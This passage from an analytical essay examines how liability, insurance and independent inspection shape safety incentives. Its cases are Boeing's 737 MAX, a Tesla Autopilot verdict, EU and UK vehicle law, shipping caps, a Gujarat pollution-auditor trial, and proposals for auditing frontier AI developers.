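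Victims can struggle to prove their case under either rule. Zarra lists programming errors, human errors, unexpected decisions by the software and hacking as possible causes of a crash. Two suppliers' systems can also cause harm together when neither has failed alone. The company usually holds the data that could show which of these explanations is right. Even if a victim proves everything, the company may be too poor to pay.

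Companies also tend to pay damages years after the decisions that led to the accident. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations worker killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). The award came seven years after the crash and ten years after Boeing made MCAS stronger. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value $29 million due in ten years at about $11 million today. Courts can add interest to make up for the delay, but the managers who made the decision may have retired before the company pays.

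### Boeing's $20 billion loss

Boeing is a useful test because its losses were very large and it was rich enough to pay them. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020, which directly cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion. Lost sales may have cost another $60 billion, though the pandemic caused some of the cancellations.

Requiring simulator training could have cost Boeing up to about $400 million in price reductions under the Southwest contract. Risking $20 billion to save $400 million pays off on average only if the added chance of the loss is below 2%. Avoiding the training was worth more to Boeing than the Southwest discount, because other airlines wanted to avoid it too. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence later estimated that a simulator requirement would cost Boeing $5 billion, which would raise the break-even chance to 25%. No public document shows anyone at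 Boeing making this comparison.

The best-supported explanation is that Boeing underestimated the risk. Its hazard assessment relied on pilots to stop MCAS in time. If managers thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that MCAS would ground the fleet, the expected cost of a $20 billion loss would have been only $2 million. A loss ten times as large would have raised that to $20 million, so heavier damages would have made little difference unless they led someone to check the estimate.

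Delay explains much less. The groundings began three years after the MCAS redesign, and at a 10% discount rate, $20 billion in three years is worth $15 billion today, still nearly 40 times the Southwest discount.

Personal rewards may have mattered more. Boeing rewarded staff for keeping to the schedule and avoiding simulator training, while shareholders bore most of the $20 billion loss. Jim McNerney, the chief executive who launched the MAX, retired before either crash, and his successor, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019. The next chief executive, Dave Calhoun, stood to receive a multimillion-dollar bonus if the MAX returned to service. The staff rewards could also have contributed to the underestimate, because staff had little to gain from finding a reason to delay. This is an inference, and the engineers may simply have been wrong.

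Boeing still argued against simulator training after the Lion Air crash, when having underestimated the risk was a weaker excuse. It was working on a software fix by then and may have thought the danger would soon be over.

Without the groundings, Boeing's bill might have been far smaller. The first settlements with Lion Air families were about $1.2 million each, according to press reports. At that rate, compensating the families of all 346 victims would have cost $415 million, about as much as the largest possible Southwest discount. At $29 million each, the total would have been $10 billion. The size of the award therefore matters a great deal, but much of the financial pressure on Boeing came from regulators who kept the aircraft grounded and airlines that wanted compensation.

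The families also wanted an admission of fault. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that in August of that year Naoise Connolly Ryan heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom for the first time. Investors have had more difficulty. According to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*, an appeals court ruled in July 2026 that a lower court had wrongly allowed shareholders to sue as a group over Boeing's alleged concealment of safety problems.

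### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it filed an agreement to defer prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than the Southwest discount could have cost.

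According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Department said in May 2024 that Boeing had broken that agreement by failing to run an adequate programme for preventing and detecting fraud. A year later the Department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing took remedial action and paid $1.1 billion. The money covers fines and compensation for families, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025).

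Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said he had no authority to reject the deal, though he thought it did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families lost their appeal in March 2026, and the court refused to rehear it in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the Fifth Circuit had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and then rejected it as too late. The court reasoned that Boeing's breach had released the government from the agreement, which left nothing to challenge. It also held that victims have no general right to appeal when prosecutors drop a case.

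Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement, which gives the company a reason to comply. But Boeing broke the first agreement and still avoided a conviction. The only employee to stand trial was the former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

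Tesla had won or settled many similar cases. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Florida victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused their lawyers' offer to settle for $60 million.

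In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

| Damages | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for the victims' losses | About $129 million |
| Tesla's share of that compensation | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| **Total for Tesla to pay** | **$242.6 million** |

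The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's own speed control. The brief adds that braking for objects beside the road would cause more false alarms, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering new safety technology.

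False alarms are a valid concern, but only for the braking. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera, so two of the three safeguards were already practical. It is less certain that they would have saved Benavides, because McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

The case also shows how much depends on who holds the evidence. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had no further data from the crash, but an outside researcher retrieved some. In October 2025 the judge penalised the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had said it made a mistake and did not withhold the data on purpose.

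Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. A Florida bill to restrict such liability died in committee in March, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

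There is an economic argument for punitive damages even when a company meant no harm. If a company pays for only one in four of the crashes it should pay for, it must pay four times the harm in that case to have the right incentive. Tesla's total is 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be about right if victims succeeded in one case in six. The states' limit would make the total four times the share, which would be right if they succeeded in one in four. Outsiders cannot calculate the true rate because of confidential settlements. By this reasoning, the verdict is too high if most victims already receive fair settlements.

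### Who pays in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car had a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 introduced this rule, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps it within a wider system for approving self-driving cars, which the government plans to have fully working in the second half of 2027. The 2024 Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself.

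This does more to compensate victims than to give carmakers an incentive to improve safety. If it costs £100,000 to prove a software defect, an insurer has no reason to pursue a carmaker over a single £50,000 claim. It might do so if it had hundreds of similar claims, or if carmakers agreed in advance to share their data and the cost.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) puts more of the liability on manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, so cars that reached it earlier stay under the older rules. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for a defective product, and software counts as a product. A company that builds robotaxis for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

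Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. Under the directive, they lose that defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that sells a product with defective software and fixes it later therefore remains liable in the meantime. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective; if it did, companies might hesitate to release improvements.

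The victim still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to establish:

- A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.
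- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut all of these presumptions. A liable company owes the victim full compensation even if a third party contributed to the harm. In a European case like the one in Key Largo, a carmaker whose system was defective could owe the bystanders all of the compensation rather than a third of it, and would then have to seek a contribution from the driver. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, so the total could still be much lower than in Florida.

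A company may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This could matter for rare software faults that appear only after millions of miles. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep this defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. By August 2026 only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted the national laws that the directive requires.

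### Limits on shipowners' liability

Shipping law caps a shipowner's liability for an accident. Under an international convention of 1976, since amended, the cap depends on the size of the ship rather than the harm it does. For a ship of 10,000 gross tons, it is roughly $9 million for property damage and $18 million for deaths and injuries. For ships of up to 2,000 tons, which would include most uncrewed survey vessels, the figures are about $2 million and $4 million. Separate rules cover oil pollution. Owners lose this protection only if they cause the loss intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen.

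In the basic model, a company whose liability is capped at $27 million for $500 million of harm bears about 5% of the harm and spends nothing on safety. A real owner would spend something, since it could also lose its ship and its customers. Caps also make it easier to buy insurance for the whole liability, so victims are more likely to collect the money.

US law can limit an owner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus its earnings from the voyage. After the container ship Dali destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, its owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $44 million, although replacing the bridge will cost billions. A company that supplies software for an autonomous ship may not qualify for this limit, so victims would have a reason to sue it instead of the owner.

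### Whether insurers can enforce safety

Charging dangerous companies more for insurance can make autonomous vehicles safer only if insurers can recognise safety before the claims arrive. Suppose a company could spend $3 million to prevent $5 million of insured harm from its fleet. It gains $2 million if the insurer lowers the premium by $5 million, but loses $3 million if the insurer cannot tell that the fleet has become safer and leaves the premium unchanged.

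Koopman replies in his blog, Safe Autonomy, that a policy shows only that an insurer thinks it can cover a risk profitably. He accepts that insurers will restrain egregiously dangerous vehicles. But if a vehicle costs $1 a mile to run and insurance is 5 cents of that, even eliminating every claim would save only 5% of the cost. A developer that spends more than $1 million a day on engineering to pursue a market it hopes is worth a trillion dollars will not delay a launch for a saving of that size.

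Robotaxi companies rarely disclose their premiums, but claims data allow a rough check. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found two injury claims and nine property claims, compared with about 26 and 78 expected from human drivers. If an average injury claim costs $30,000 and a property claim $6,500, claims would cost about 5 cents a mile for human drivers, which matches Koopman's figure, and half a cent for Waymo.

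At the rate Waymo was driving in early 2026, that difference is worth about $10 million a year, enough to cover ten days of the engineering budget in Koopman's example. At 10 billion miles a year, it would be worth about $460 million. The data therefore support Koopman's argument as it applies to a new service, but insurance costs could matter much more to a large, mature one. The data also support part of the opposing claim, since a safer fleet does cost less to insure.

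Koopman also points out that motorcyclists die 27 times as often per mile as people in cars but pay about half as much for insurance, because motorcycles do less damage to property. Motorcyclists ride fewer miles, but even if they rode only a fifth as far, they would pay just 2.5 times as much per mile. The comparison is weaker for robotaxis because a motorcyclist's liability policy mainly covers harm to other people, whereas a robotaxi company can also be liable to its own passengers.

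Insurance discounts for driver assistance may go to the wrong party. In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile while Full Self-Driving was on. Owners keep that saving, so Tesla benefits only if cheaper insurance helps it sell more cars or subscriptions. If the system gets more dangerous, the owner pays the higher premium.

Low policy limits weaken the incentive further. Koopman reports that US states require between $25,000 and $5 million of coverage for autonomous vehicles. An insurer with a $5 million limit would pay only 17% of an award the size of the Ryan family's, and has no reason to charge for the rest. He suspects that insurers may also offer low prices to win early customers, since the limit caps their losses. Requiring $100 million of coverage would give insurers a reason to assess the risk of a catastrophe before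 setting a price, and would ensure that victims could collect even if a start-up had few assets.

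## Approval, inspection and who pays the inspector

An insurer that can't tell a safe fleet from a dangerous one would value an independent inspector's opinion, and so would regulators and passengers. But the company that wants a good result often chooses and pays the inspector, and sometimes the inspector is its own employee.

Suppose an inspector earns $1,000 a year from a client that would stay for another five years but would leave if it failed an inspection. An honest failing report would cost the inspector $5,000. A false pass has a 1% chance of being discovered, in which case the inspector would lose a licence worth $100,000. The expected cost of lying is therefore $1,000, so the inspector profits by lying. Rechecking enough of the work to raise the chance of detection above 5% would remove that profit. Having a third party assign and pay the inspector would also remove it, because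 an honest report would no longer cost the inspector any income, though the client could still offer a bribe.

### A trial with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested these remedies together in a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the regulator.

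Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. They did this even though the rules already required them to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be stripped of their licence for a false report.

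The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

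The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot readings that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

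"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the soot limit, while the engineers found that 59% did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution when the plant was not paying them. The new system therefore probably did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Plant owners had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

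The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, but Duflo and colleagues argue that they work best together. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the rechecks. Randomly assigned auditors would still cut corners if the price did not cover the cost of the work.

The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Another engineer can repeat a soot reading within days, and can just as easily repeat a brake test or replay recorded scenes through driving software. But two competent engineers can honestly disagree about how quickly a surprised pilot will respond.

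### Boeing employees who check Boeing

Under delegated certification, a Boeing engineer who checks the company's aircraft for the FAA depends on Boeing alone for salary and promotion. This conflict of interest is in one way worse than that of the auditors in Gujarat, who had other clients.

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years and set up the current system in 2005. It intended manufacturers' employees to handle well-understood or low-risk designs so its own engineers could concentrate on new and critical ones. But on the 737 MAX, the share of delegated tasks grew from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

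That same month, Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA. More than 520 took part, and 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. They blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. Business Insider reported that 29% of engineers in the survey felt pressure from managers to certify systems they had designed themselves, but others have described that figure as the share who feared consequences for reporting pressure.

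Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed to Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure, but they may still have been afraid to do it. The survey doesn't show that anyone approved something unsafe. However, the committee found that some representatives who knew of problems with the MAX raised them inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, which the rules allowed.

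The FAA already had reason to worry in 2015, when Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 enforcement cases and investigations. These had found that some of these representatives were acting for Boeing instead of the agency. The settlement barred the two most senior representatives from advocating for the company, and Boeing risked another $24 million in penalties if it broke the agreement. The initial payment was a weak deterrent because it was only about 0.015% of Boeing's gross profit over the previous five years or so.

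There is still a good case for delegation. A manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and aviation authorities around the world rely on them. Government inspectors are also scarce. In March 2026 Mitch Behm, the US transportation department's deputy inspector general, told Congress that shortages made it difficult for the FAA to complete all its required inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). Some inspectors were doing checks remotely that usually require a visit.

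US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. That record shows that an industry can be very safe even when much of its certification is delegated, but it doesn't prove that delegation made flying safer.

Government staff can feel commercial pressure too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56% thought there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. Replacing Boeing's representatives with government employees would therefore reduce the conflict of interest but not eliminate it.

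Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. The agency must also review critical new design features before it delegates their certification. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems such as MCAS.

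The law raised the chance and cost of getting caught, but Boeing still pays the people who check its aircraft. Surveys suggest slow improvement. In 2019, 44% of these representatives reported undue pressure, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. In a later survey, 49% said interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% said it had worsened. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that nearly a quarter of respondents to a company survey still worried about retaliation for raising safety issues.

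### Returning airworthiness certificates to Boeing

On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken over this task for the MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Each certificate covers one finished aircraft. As Airways pointed out, the decision does not let Boeing approve the design of either model again. Checking finished aircraft more carefully would not have exposed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, because every MAX was built to the same approved design.

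The FAA returned the authority to issue certificates to Boeing in stages. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's representatives issued them in alternating weeks. Over eight months both found comparable production quality, according to the FAA (2026). The agency also argued that its inspectors could now spend more time finding problems earlier in production, when they are easier to reach and fix. It will continue to inspect the factories and assess Boeing's safety culture.

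The FAA's decision to let Boeing resume certifying its own jets as airworthy matters commercially because Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without a certificate. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) called the underlying improvement in quality crucial to Boeing's plans to raise production and deliveries. Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026) reported that the FAA had also limited MAX production after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024, and that it gradually raised the cap from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

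Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the aircraft came from the same factories. If Boeing's representatives were more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems in their weeks than the FAA did in its own. But they knew that the company's authority depended on the comparison, so they might relax once it ended. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineers repeated individual readings without warning. The FAA could similarly choose a few aircraft at random each month and inspect them again just after Boeing had passed them. A 5% sample of 40 aircraft a month would require only two extra inspections.

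It is also unclear how good the results had to be, because the FAA's July announcement gives neither a pass mark nor the number of defects each side found. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA had no criteria for returning authority to Boeing and had failed to make Boeing provide enough detail about alleged undue pressure on its representatives. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), the same audit found that the FAA didn't use data to decide which parts of production to inspect and could not tell whether violations were recurring.

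The inspector general opened another audit in November 2026, partly because of the Alaska Airlines accident. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported that it covers how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* reported that it also covers the agency's revised method of assessing risk. The audit does not directly review the July decision to return the certificates, but its findings will be relevant because the FAA justified that decision partly by promising better oversight of production.

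### Shipowners choose the inspector and the flag

A shipowner usually chooses and pays the classification society that inspects the ship. The owner also chooses the flag state, and many flag states authorise the same societies to carry out the inspections that international law requires. A strict society can therefore lose business, and a strict flag state can lose the fees it earns from registered ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, most of it owned by companies based elsewhere.

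Several things discourage classification societies from being lenient. Insurers and cargo owners often insist on a reputable one. Members of the societies' main association have to share a ship's inspection history when its owner switches between them, which makes it harder to avoid an overdue repair. Courts can also hold a society responsible. After the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999 and polluted the coast, French courts found the Italian society RINA partly to blame.

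Port inspectors can board a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe, even when its own classification society has certified it. European ports inspect ships more often if the ships' flag has a poor record, and each delay costs the owner money, so owners have a reason to pay for a good flag. The shipowner doesn't choose the inspector, which makes these visits rather like the repeated readings in Gujarat. But a port inspector can spot a seized lifeboat winch much more easily than a flaw in navigation software.

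The IMO's code for autonomous cargo ships leaves this structure in place. The code is voluntary for now, so each flag state decides whether to use it, and the ships must still satisfy existing conventions. The IMO plans to learn from the first ships and adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

Under the code, the applicant must define how and where the ship will operate and assess what could go wrong. The ship needs a safe way to respond when it goes outside those limits or a critical system fails. The flag state, or a classification society acting for it, checks the ship and any remote control centre before the ship enters service and at later surveys. The flag state can withdraw its approval, and a port state can detain the ship.

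Until 2032, flag states could compete for autonomous ships by making approval easier. Some competition would be useful because it could reveal which requirements add cost without improving safety. However, regulators will learn little from a flag state that does not share records of its ships' accidents and near misses. Publishing those records could be a condition of the voluntary certificate and would cost far less than another round of trials.

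### Approving cars and robotaxis

Road vehicle regulators differ most in whether they examine the driving software before it reaches the public.

| Rules | Subject of the check | Timing | Who checks | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal standards | Equipment and crash protection, with no general test of driving ability | Company certifies before sale; regulator tests samples and investigates later | Manufacturer, then NHTSA | NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation, but companies usually recall vehicles themselves |
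| California permits | Test experience, operating conditions, insurance and emergency plans | Before driverless tests, before public service and after incidents | DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Either agency can suspend its own permit; the DMV can also restrict operations |
| Britain's 2024 Act, once fully in force | Ability to drive safely and legally without supervision | Before authorisation and throughout use | Government agencies | Government can restrict, suspend or withdraw authorisation |

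US self-certification is quick and makes the company responsible for compliance. But a car with ordinary controls can meet every federal standard without NHTSA testing how its software drives, so the agency relies heavily on what it learns after cars are on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems, and since 2025 they have had five days to report the most serious ones. These reports can reveal a pattern, but they come from the company under scrutiny and don't include how many miles its cars have driven.

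California can act faster because a company needs the state's permission to operate. The DMV could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 without halting its service on city streets. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, a Waymo in San Bruno went unticketed because police had no such option. But the DMV still relies on companies for honest information, which Cruise did not provide after the dragging in 2023.

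Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. Companies may be more open with these inspectors than with an agency that could suspend their service, though no one can test that until the system is running.

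Bills in the U.S. Congress would change what companies have to prove. The SELF DRIVE Act, drafted in the House in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. It would also let each manufacturer build as many as 90,000 vehicles a year that are exempt from some federal standards, up from 2,500, and would limit the states' power to set their own rules. The Senate's Stay in Your Lane Act, introduced in 2025, would make companies define their vehicles' operating conditions and keep the vehicles within them.

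Requiring a safety case would improve on self-certification if NHTSA had the staff to challenge it. If nobody rechecked the evidence, the company would still be judging its own safety, and giving up California's power to suspend a service in exchange for the requirement would be a bad trade. The state can act while a federal investigation is still gathering documents.

### The cost of waiting for approval

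Delaying a safe service also hurts people. Based on Waymo's reported crash rates and early 2026 mileage, keeping a similar service off the road for six months would mean roughly 320 more injury crashes. The public would notice a crash by a newly approved robotaxi far more than the crashes an earlier launch might have prevented, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious.

A regulator deciding whether to approve a new developer doesn't know whether its cars will be as safe as Waymo's. If their injury crash rate were twice the human rate in Waymo's comparison, the same six months of driving would cause almost 400 extra injury crashes. Staged approval limits the damage from both approving unsafe cars and delaying safe ones, because a small fleet on a few streets can start sooner and each expansion can depend on the results.

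Approval also favours large companies if its cost doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. An approval that costs $20 million adds $200 to each car in a fleet of 100,000 but $20,000 to each car in a fleet of 1,000. Big manufacturers can also afford to employ staff who know the regulator's procedures, and they may welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out. But a small company's cars are no less dangerous to pedestrians, so they should meet the same safety standard.

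A better answer is to lower the cost of proving safety. Regulators could accept tests done in other countries, which would have avoided the need to approve the Airbus Zephyr drone twice. They could also provide shared test tracks and recorded scenes, so that each start-up doesn't have to build its own.

A per-mile fee on operators to fund inspectors would also help. At 1 cent a mile, a company driving 4 million miles a week would pay about $2 million a year, while a 100,000-mile trial would pay $1,000. The regulator could assign inspectors at random and pay some of them to repeat others' work. This would copy the main features of the Gujarat trial without forcing a small company to pay as much as Waymo. Small trials might need more inspection per mile, in which case larger operators would be subsidising potential competitors and would probably object.

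### Auditing AI developers

Regulators face a similar choice over whether company employees, government staff or outside inspectors should check the most advanced AI systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw on other industries' experience to propose outside auditors with access to confidential information. They distrust companies that check their own work, as Boeing's representatives did. But they also doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise and staff, and the same concern is one of the main arguments for delegating aircraft certification.

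The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest, at which auditors rely more on what the company tells them, as a starting point for advanced AI in general. Companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second level, at which auditors see more private information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

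An audit would also lapse when its main assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the system. Robotaxi regulators face the same problem when a software update makes earlier test results less relevant.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, to keep them independent. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit public companies. Some co-authors work for firms that could gain business from such a system, including the product-testing company UL Solutions.

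Their proposal is less definite about who should pay. It calls for urgent work on alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat trial offers one, but assigning auditors at random was easy there because the trial had at least 34 audit firms each year and hundreds of plants. Only a few organisations can currently examine the most advanced AI systems, and they may hope to work for the same few developers again. A central fund could still pay them, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests before the developer learned which tests were in the sample.
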